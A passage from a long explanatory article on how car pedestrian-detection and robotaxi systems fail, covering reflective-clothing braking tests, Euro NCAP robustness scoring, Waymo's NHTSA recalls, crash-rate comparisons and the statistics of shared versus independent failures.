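| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **All cars, of 20** | **18** | **19** | **12** | **13** |

At night, the Accord reacted in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes. It avoided two collisions and reduced the impact speed in the third to 17.5 kilometres per hour. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five runs.

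Pooling the four cars hides this failure. The number of collisions avoided at night rose from 12 to 13 of 20, which would suggest that high-visibility clothing helped slightly, even though one car had stopped reacting altogether. The number of night runs in which a car braked automatically fell from 17 to 15, because the Accord braked in three fewer runs and the Malibu in one more.

The number of avoided collisions also depends on both detection and when the car brakes. The Tesla gave a warning in all 20 of its runs, so the increase from 4 to 5 avoided collisions at night doesn't show that the clothing made the dummy easier to detect. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla never applied its automatic brakes. It stopped roughly 20 centimetres short of the dummy in three runs because an electric car slows when the driver releases the accelerator, and it hit the dummy at about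 26 kilometres per hour in the other two runs.

The Malibu's improvement is also hard to interpret, because earlier detection was evidently not enough to prevent some collisions. Two of its five night runs with high-visibility clothing ended in a collision, and those two had the earliest warnings, at about 16 and 18 metres. In both, the car did not brake until it was about 6 metres away.

### What five runs can show

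The Accord's result looks dramatic, but five runs per outfit leave a lot of room for luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures how much. Suppose that clothing made no difference and that the Accord was going to react in three of its ten night runs whatever the dummy wore. There are 120 ways to choose which three runs those would be. In ten of them, all three fall among the five runs with ordinary clothes, so the probability is

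$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{10}{120} \approx 0.083$$

Three reactions to high-visibility clothing and none to ordinary clothes would have been equally surprising. Counting both possibilities doubles the probability to 0.17, well above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. The corresponding probability for collisions avoided, 2 of 5 against 0 of 5, is 0.44.

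The test had little chance of detecting even a total failure, so a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the clothing was harmless. Suppose the Accord never reacts to this clothing at night and reacts to ordinary clothes 60% of the time. With five runs per outfit, the result would be significant only if the car reacted to ordinary clothes at least four times, which would happen only about a third of the time. With ten runs per outfit, the same proportions (6 reactions against 0) would have given a p-value of 0.01.

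The order of the runs is another weakness. AAA's engineers completed all the runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes before changing its outfit. Anything else that changed during the night, such as moisture on the windscreen, would therefore have affected the two sets of runs differently. Alternating the outfits would have removed this problem and required only extra time to dress the dummy. A general fault in the car is less likely, since a dealer had calibrated its sensors and it avoided all ten collisions by day.

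The IIHS tests make it more likely that the Accord's failure was real. The CR-V, another Honda, braked at least some of the time for black and white clothes under street lighting, but never for the reflective jacket or the strips. Similar patterns would have had to arise by chance in separate tests of two different models. But the dummies wore different reflective clothing in the two studies, and neither study establishes how much software the two cars share.

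The evidence for the Mazda's failure with the strips is stronger. At 20 lux it slowed by 84% on average for black clothes. With no more than six runs, it must have slowed in every one, because five perfect runs and one failure would average 83%. It never slowed for the strips. Even with four runs per outfit, the smallest likely number, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is the most striking of many possible comparisons, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but the Mazda also failed to slow for the strips at the other two light levels.

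### Why the cars might have failed

Neither study identified the cause. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have processed the strips on black cloth as separate segments instead of a whole human form. The training data may also have included too few people in reflective strips, or the detector may have learned the wrong cue, for example by associating bright reflective shapes with signs and barriers.

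A second possibility is glare. Light reflected from the jacket or strips could overexpose parts of the image or make the camera darken the whole picture until the black clothes disappear.

Glare alone does not easily explain the Mazda's results. The jacket had a much larger reflective area than the strips, yet the Mazda slowed by more than half for the jacket and not at all for the strips. This suggests the pattern mattered, although the two materials may also have differed in brightness. Glare remains a plausible explanation for the Honda, which responded to neither.

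The third possibility concerns how a car combines data from its sensors. All three cars in the IIHS study had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar, but Kidd and Spivey do not specify which two. If the radar detects an object ahead but the camera fails to identify it as a person, software designed to avoid braking for harmless objects might not brake. The same camera error could therefore lead to a collision in one car and a safe stop in another that combines its sensor data differently.

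To separate some of these explanations, engineers could repeat the track test with ordinary white cloth in place of the reflective strips. If the car still failed to brake, the pattern would be the likely cause. If it braked normally, the reflected light would be the better explanation. Recordings of the camera images and the detector's confidence scores would narrow the explanations further, but usually only the manufacturer can obtain them.

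In AAA's daytime runs, none of the four cars had trouble with high-visibility clothes. The Accord began braking at an average of 11.5 metres for them and 11.4 metres for ordinary clothes. Fluorescent cloth is most vivid in daylight, so a detector that mistook its colour for a sign, as may have happened in the yellow-clothing case, should have had trouble in these runs. The Accord's failure at night therefore probably had more to do with reflected light or darkness than with colour alone. The runs covered only one scene on an empty track, and a worker among cones and signs could be harder to detect.

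The cars' margins at night may also matter. The Camry started braking about 13 metres away, whichever outfit the dummy wore. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the Accord didn't react at all in two runs, and in the others it started braking between 6 and 10 metres away. It was already close to failing to detect the dummy, so a small drop in the detector's confidence could have made it fail completely.

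### The manufacturers' replies

Honda and Mazda responded to the IIHS results, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results to improve its systems, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse the results closely to improve future models, and called the tests "non-standard". Neither company explained the failure or promised to update cars already on the road.

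Honda had confirmed to AAA that the 2024 Accord had its latest pedestrian braking system, so outdated technology doesn't explain the car's failure. However, Honda may have had too little time to act on the IIHS results before AAA's tests.

Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should still advise people to wear reflective clothing at night, because it helps human drivers see them. This is sensible, since the driver remains responsible for braking in all of these cars. IIHS had also found that automatic braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference in the dark, so a pedestrian who gave up reflective clothing to help the software detect them would probably lose more protection than they gained.

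### What the standard dummy wears

Honda was right that the clothing was non-standard. As of January 2025, the adult and child dummies in IIHS's regular ratings wore black shirts and blue trousers. In the earlier night-time version of the rating test, the CR-V had earned "advanced" and the Forester "superior", the highest rating. Buyers could not have learned from those ratings that the CR-V would not respond to a dummy in reflective clothing.

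A standard dummy makes tests repeatable and allows fair comparisons between cars. It also gives every manufacturer the same target. Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage companies to design systems too narrowly around the dummy, and they recommend that testing organisations vary its clothing. AAA made a similar recommendation to regulators and standards bodies.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, still uses adult and child dummies that follow a fixed international specification, ISO 19206-2. But since January 2026, its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has also awarded points for "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard test. One, "appearance", covers differences in colour, accessories and shape.

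Euro NCAP doesn't test variations in the dummy's appearance on the track. Instead, the manufacturer supplies its own evidence from real-world driving. Laboratories do check some other variations, such as the dummy's walking speed, and can check the effect of roadside clutter. The contents of Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) list speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare, but not clothing.

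In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks manufacturers for at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, that show the system classifying pedestrians of varied appearance. It also asks how they tested the system and how often it detected people, but they may leave out figures that are unavailable or commercially sensitive. The template sets no minimum detection rate and does not require any clip to show reflective clothing. Three successful clips chosen by the manufacturer can't show that the system rarely fails.

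The reward is small too, so a manufacturer could forgo it with little effect on the car's rating. A car can earn 5 points for pedestrian crossings, of which 0.5 are for robustness. The robustness points are split equally among ten layers in each crossing scenario, so appearance is worth 0.05 points, or 1% of the pedestrian-crossing total.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues from Euro NCAP and its partners, describes three years of development in which researchers tested four cars with dummies in a high-visibility jacket and in a dark dress. A working draft of the test plan listed reflective and dark clothing as examples of changes in appearance. The final scheme left out some variations because they were hard to repeat reliably or less relevant to real crashes.

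Palao and colleagues concede that relying on manufacturers' data, which they call a transitional measure, makes the programme "not fully independent" in this area. They note that a car can still earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness. Euro NCAP plans to expand the scheme in 2029 and expects to give robustness more weight in future. They say regulation covers robustness even less, because it mostly sets minimum performance under fixed conditions.

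Clothing should be easier to vary on a track than rain or low sun, since IIHS and AAA have already shown that it takes little more than changing the dummy's outfit. But adding one high-visibility jacket to the standard test would only give manufacturers a second fixed case to prepare for. Euro NCAP already selects some of its other variations at random to prevent this, and it could choose the dummy's clothes the same way, from a list that includes reflective strips, work clothing and plain coats in several colours.

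## What deployed robotaxi fleets have shown

Robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, so they encounter many scenes that are missing from track tests, which cover only a few chosen in advance. A US operator that finds a safety defect has to describe it to the government, and these descriptions are useful evidence of failures that testing before release missed. The failures occurred in rare scenes, such as a pickup towed at an angle or a half-closed freeway, and nobody has publicly traced any of them to a spurious visual cue. As far as the operator has explained them, most arose because the software mispredicted other vehicles or prioritized one hazard over another, not because it failed to detect something.

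Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated the cars in all these cases. It files its recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Because Waymo owns its cars, a recall usually means sending them new software, often before filing the report. The reports are Waymo's own account. It filed the five discussed below between February 2024 and July 2026, and left the field for the cause empty in all of them. In each, it reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, because they ran the same software.

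The table summarises the main cases. The figures for closed lanes come from press reports and the others from Waymo's filings.

| Failure | First incident | Cars recalled | Incidents behind the recall | Software update, in days after the first incident | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | December 2023 | 444 | 2 collisions | 9 to 32 | None known |
| Utility pole | May 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | 8 to 13 | None known |
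| Stopped school buses | September 2025 | 3,067 | At least 12 | 44 to 56 | Yes |
| Flooded road | April 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | None when Waymo filed | Not known |
| Freeway construction | April 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | 66 to 79 | Yes |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | None by late November | Freeway driving halted |

### A towed pickup and a wooden pole

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind it in that lane hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo described them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

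The federal crash reports put the collisions two minutes apart. Platform Aeronaut's copy of one, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the time as 10:25 a.m., and its copy of the other lists 10:27. One car was heading south and the other east, so the tow truck had probably turned a corner in between. The second collision was something like an unplanned repeat of an experiment, with a different car on a different stretch of road. It showed that the first was not a fluke, but not how often such a pickup appears on the road.

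The towed pickup's rearmost wheels were turned to one side and it did not follow directly behind the tow truck, so the software may have predicted its path wrongly. Waymo considered the situation exceptionally rare but still prepared an update outside its normal schedule and told NHTSA about the collisions within four days. It did not decide to file a recall until February 2024, after several more discussions with the agency. By then, every car had the new software.

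The failure that comes closest to a perception error involved a wooden utility pole. In May 2024 a Waymo car hit one at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four things had to coincide for this to happen:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
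- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

If any of these had been missing, the weakness would have stayed hidden. A similar coincidence led Metzen and colleagues' classifiers to mistake minivans for snowplows. Waymo did not explain why the pole's score was low. One guess is that a learned association could be responsible, for example if most thin upright objects in the training data were harmless plants.

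Waymo changed both the software and the map. The map change was a useful second defence because a hard edge around a pole keeps the car away even if the perception system still underrates the pole. It works only for permanent objects, so it would not protect a pedestrian.

### School buses and a failure that arrived in an update

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but from September 2025 some drove on while children were still getting on or off.

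According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an existing software feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting at a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus, and move off. The car had recognised the bus, so more training images of buses would not obviously have helped.

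According to Waymo, the old feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so miles driven on earlier software could not have revealed it. By a rough calculation, finding the failure by chance on the new software would have taken millions of miles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the August release and the end of the repair, which makes about 18 million miles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, or about one per 1.5 million miles. By the rule of three, a test would have to cover about 4.5 million miles to have a 95% chance of including at least one such event. The 100 test cars in Kalra and Paddock's example, driving day and night, would need about 75 days to cover that distance, and would have to start again with every release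 that changed the relevant software.

There were probably more violations than citations, because police can issue a citation only if somebody has seen or filmed the car. Engineers can replay recorded school bus stops in a simulator instead of waiting to meet new ones, but they have to think to do this even after changes that are not specifically about school buses.

Several groups noticed the failure separately. Waymo's monitoring detected the first event the company knows of, on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Atlanta that stopped at a bus on 22 September, then drove around it, close to students getting off. NHTSA already thought earlier incidents were likely, given the fleet's mileage.

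The most systematic record came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. None of the events in Waymo's recall led to a collision, so without cameras or witnesses many would have gone unnoticed outside the company. School buses are unusual in carrying equipment to catch this offence, whereas no outside camera routinely records a car that passes too close to somebody in a yellow coat.

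### Whether the school-bus fix held

Waymo installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin district's lawyer wrote a letter citing 19 violations, five of them since Waymo announced the update. Those five are weak evidence against the fix because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. In early December, Waymo announced a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

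The district also tried to help Waymo collect data. In early December it lent the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Waymo said the work covered "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Collecting more examples is sensible if a system has seen too few, but seven buses in one parking lot can't reproduce the traffic around a real stop. The district's transport director said another two or three violations followed.

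The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. In early March, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported a total of 25 tickets, so the pace had slowed. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told the newspaper that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

One of the January violations had a different cause from the one in the recall. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a street in Austin, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus,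 four of them before the Waymo car did.

The update fixed one cause of the illegal passes by stopping the software from prioritizing moving out of the way, but a wrong answer from a person could still cause one. The question also suggests that the software could not tell whether the signals were on, which would be a perception problem.

Other violations may have happened before the recalled software was released in August. Education Week (2026) reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* counts those in Austin from the first week of classes in August. These dates may only mark when counting began, but the recalled software can't explain any violations that happened before its release.

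In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and the agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

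A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query. Suppose that year contained 36 weeks of school and the weekly number of incidents fell by two-thirds. The later period would still produce as many incidents as 12 weeks at the old rate, which is more than the nine weeks before the repair. The fleet also grew. The regulator's statement is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but we can't infer much from it about how much the fix helped.

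The repair or later changes seem to have helped in Austin, since at most a handful of the 25 tickets the school district counted can date from after the repair. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is some evidence of improvement in Austin, where every school bus has a camera, but much weaker evidence elsewhere.

### Flooded roads and freeway construction

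On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but still drove in. Perception had worked, but the software responded wrongly to what it detected. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was the fastest response in any of the recalls, because restricting where cars drive doesn't require new software. The restriction didn't fix the underlying weakness, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

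In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 incidents in freeway construction zones, the first of which happened the same month. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began its review the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

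Despite those measures, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the software may have detected the cones but treated something else as the greater danger. The second is a failure of perception, which could in principle involve a spurious cue or too few training examples. It is unclear from this wording how many of the seven cars had each problem, or whether some had both.

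The 13 incidents also provide less information than 13 independent failures would, because they happened on only three days. Several cars may have met the same closure and repeated one failure under nearly the same conditions. The effective sample size for judging how many kinds of closure the software mishandles is closer to three than to 13, although all 13 incidents count when judging the danger to people working at the closures.

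The June update addressed both parts of the explanation. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handles planned closures and let remote workers give more help. It began the update on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

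The yellow-clothing failure also involved construction zones. Nothing in Waymo's filing suggests that its cars fail to detect workers. But when a car enters a closed lane at speed, the workers there have lost one layer of protection and depend on the car's pedestrian detector.

### The California ban and two more recalls

Waymo's freeway update did not end the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Measured from the end of June, that is 11 incidents in about 19 weeks, compared with 13 in just over five weeks in spring, so the update may have reduced the problem. The comparison is rough, because the spring period runs from the first incident to the last and the autumn count starts only in October.

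California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers and equipment present, and called the cars' freeway driving an imminent hazard. Three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo soon stopped freeway driving nationwide.

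Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes had no software remedy yet, so the halt was the only protection. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Rivers, whose article draws on the recall documents, puts the size of the recalls at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Another report gave 3,871, the same number as in the June filing, which covered only the fifth generation. That number was probably carried over, and 4,488 is the better figure.

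The other recall concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. A single collision prompted it. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, and something then briefly hid the officer from view, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to tell whether the update will prevent similar collisions.

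Unlike most of the others, this case involves an officer whom the cameras could see at one moment and not the next. A detector that works frame by frame cannot detect the officer when something blocks the view, so the rest of the software has to keep track of both the officer and the instruction. Tests on single images, including most of the audits of pedestrian detectors, would not reveal a failure to do this.

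During a shooting in central Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance's path, and the ambulance driver had to take another route. A police officer moved the car within two minutes of reaching it, and local officials said the blockage had not significantly hindered the response. By then, Austin had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police directions, according to The Texas Tribune. That total covers several companies and is given without mileage, so the records are better evidence of the variety of problems than of their frequency.

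### Crash rates against human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo claims that its cars crash far less than people do. Rivers reports that in September 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Waymo had earlier told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks, a reduction of about 92%.

Both figures come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Such comparisons depend heavily on the human benchmark, because crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, and people often don't report minor crashes. But even if the true human rate were only half of what Waymo assumed, a 95% reduction would fall only to 90%.

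Waymo has also driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries. NHTSA noted that the cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, the total would have reached about 240 million by late November 2026, and the fleet has grown since that estimate. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, detecting a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, and detecting a reduction of 90% or more would take far fewer.

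The evidence that robotaxis are safer than human drivers is much weaker for deaths than for injuries. Adie Tomer, a transport researcher at the Brookings Institution, told The Texas Tribune that autonomous vehicles' fatality rate "is already much lower", and he may well be right. But at the US average that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.6 deaths in 240 million miles, and by luck they would cause none about 7% of the time. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would therefore narrowly fail to show a lower rate at the usual 95% confidence.

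Single crashes are hard to interpret. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. The weaknesses that audits found in detecting children and partly hidden people may have contributed. But a child behind an SUV may be invisible to any camera until the last moment, and a careful human driver might have hit the child too. A car can also reduce that risk by slowing down near a school before any child appears, which depends little on its detector.

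A fleet can have a low crash rate despite the failures in the recalls, because most of those failures hardly affect it. Waymo reported no collisions from the failures involving school buses or closed freeway lanes, so they don't add to its crash count. A fleet could illegally pass every school bus for months, putting children at risk, and keep an excellent crash rate as long as it hit no one.

The more useful figure would be the share of encounters that go wrong. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. Dividing the number of illegal passes by the number of encounters would give the equivalent of a slice's error rate. Comparing that rate with the same rate for human drivers would show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at this task. Austin's raw totals of about 25 and 7,000 can't show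 this. Outsiders can't yet work out Waymo's rate because the regulator's count of incidents is confidential.

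## Why a shared failure differs from many separate ones

Waymo could report that all of its recalled cars had the defect because they all ran the same software. A group of 4,488 human drivers could not be assumed to share a defect, because each learned to drive separately. This difference is the basis for the argument that deployment at scale makes a rare failure systemic. A large fleet encounters rare situations every week, all its cars fail in the same ones, and the failures affect the same kind of person. There may also be so many kinds of rare failure that fixing them one at a time hardly reduces the danger.

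### How a rare event becomes routine

If a fleet has $N$ cars, and each car meets a situation $m$ times a year and fails with probability $p$ each time, then

$$\text{expected failures a year} = N \times m \times p$$

A failure that happens once per million miles would affect someone who drives 10,000 miles a year about once in a century. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would have two such failures a week.

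The expected number is not the chance of at least one failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a language model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

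They also put 313 harmful requests to several models repeatedly to see how many more would produce a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. Testing each request only once would therefore have missed most of the requests that eventually produced one.

A shared failure differs from many separate ones because the failures happen together. Exposure alone does not explain the difference, since the formula works equally well for 4,488 people, and human drivers as a group cover far more miles than any robotaxi fleet.

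### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 4,488 drivers each meet someone in yellow clothing ten times a year. Each driver has a 1% chance of having a defect that makes them miss half of these people, and drivers without the defect miss none. The number of drivers matches the size of Waymo's November recalls, and the other figures are invented.

A driver with the defect misses five people a year on average, so the average over all drivers is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the expected total is 4,488 × 0.05, or about 224. The spread depends on the variance of one driver's misses, $M$. For a driver with the defect, the number of misses has a mean of 5 and a variance of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the average of its square is 5² + 2.5 = 27.5. Over all drivers,

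$$\text{Var}(M) = 0.01 \times 27.5 - 0.05^2 = 0.2725$$

If the defects are independent, the variances add up to 4,488 × 0.2725 ≈ 1,223, and the standard deviation is the square root of this, about 35. In nearly every year the total will be between 150 and 300.

If one model drives every car, either all the cars have the defect or none do. There is a 1% chance that the fleet misses half of its 44,880 encounters, or about 22,440 people, and a 99% chance that it misses nobody. The expected total is still 0.01 × 22,440 ≈ 224, but the standard deviation is now about 2,230. In a third case, ten separately developed models each drive a tenth of the cars.

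| Source of the defects | Expected misses a year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year without misses | Misses caused by one defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver separately | 224 | 35 | Almost 0% | 5 |
| Ten models | 224 | 706 | 90% | 2,244 |
| One model | 224 | 2,233 | 99% | 22,440 |

Real drivers are neither fully independent nor identical. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses of any two drivers, the variance of the total is

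$$N \, \text{Var}(M) \, \big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

With this many drivers, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 35 to about 237.

A miss doesn't always lead to a collision, because the person may be on the pavement, the detector may find them a moment later, or another sensor may stop the car. If one miss in 1,000 led to a collision, the fleet with the shared defect would have about 22 collisions in a year, compared with about one every four or five years if the defects were separate.

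Someone who cares only about the expected number of victims has no reason so far to prefer one arrangement to another. But whether failures are shared or separate affects how much a good record proves. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that forecasts of crash rates often assume random, independent failures. Putting the same computer driver in every car lets a fleet learn together, but it also allows what safety engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once. A bad software update could do this, and so could a power cut that turns off the traffic lights for hundreds of cars. Millions of uneventful miles are little evidence about the risk from either event if neither happened during those miles.

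### Who bears the failures

Most research on shared failures concerns hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

Their main result is that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. Two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same list. Each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm has to take that ranking's second choice. If the second firm used its own ranking, it might still get its first choice, which in their model is better on average than the shared ranking's second choice when the two rankings disagree. At some levels of accuracy,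 each firm therefore gains by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than they would have with their own rankings.

This result doesn't apply to cars, because it depends on firms being unable to hire the same person, and cars don't compete for pedestrians. Even in hiring, the loss may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

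A measure of concentration from Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, is more useful here. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. For $k$ systems, they compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

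A value of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than chance predicts. Take the invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians, in which a detector misses 60% of the 20 people in yellow and 1% of everyone else. Suppose that a second company's detector has the same weakness but otherwise makes its own mistakes. The share of pedestrians whom both detectors miss is then

$$0.002 \times 0.6^2 + 0.998 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.082\%$$

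If the two detectors failed independently, both would miss 0.0125% of pedestrians, so $H$ is about 6.6. People in yellow make up 0.2% of pedestrians but about 88% of those whom both detectors miss. Two copies of one detector make exactly the same mistakes on the same images, which gives an $H$ of about 89. Two cars on a street see a person from different angles, so $H$ for a real fleet would probably lie between 6.6 and 89.

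Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components make outcomes more alike. In one experiment, they trained models for two or three related predictions, such as whether a person has a job and whether they have health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from its own sample. Sharing the records usually raised $H$ but barely changed the models' error rates, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

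Sharing a model gave mixed results. On the task of spotting earrings and necklaces in celebrity portraits, separate networks trained only on the portraits failed on the same people more often than networks adapted from CLIP did. The researchers had expected the reverse, and suggest that CLIP's much larger training set kept the adapted networks from learning the quirks of the portraits. If so, separately built detectors could still share a blind spot when their companies all record footage in dry weather and away from roadworks. A 2023 analysis of deployed systems by Toups and colleagues again found that different systems tended to fail on the same cases.

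The car and detector tests described earlier suggest that different systems have at least partly different weaknesses. The Forester stopped for a dummy wearing reflective strips, but the CR-V and the CX-5 hit it. Some detectors recognised the orange car that another labelled a truck.

A pedestrian needs every car to detect them, whereas a job applicant needs only one firm to say yes, so using many different models would not necessarily make pedestrians safer. If ten models each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw that makes them miss people in yellow, the chance that at least one has it is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single model. Using more models makes it more likely that some cars miss people in yellow, but less likely that all of them do.

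*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared hiring algorithm leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms would, because the number of jobs is the same. This defense of monoculture does not apply to a fleet of vehicles, because nothing fixes the number of pedestrians the fleet misses. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people where the number excluded is not fixed, and give film awards as an example.

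A single shared model changes how much danger one person faces. Suppose that 100 cars pass a road worker in yellow during a shift, and that a defective driver fails to detect the worker half the time. If 1% of the drivers have separate defects, there is an average of half a failure per shift, and about 60% of shifts have none. If one defective model drives every car, about 50 cars fail to detect the worker on every shift, and the worker can't avoid the danger by watching out for a few bad drivers.

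### Many rare cases added together

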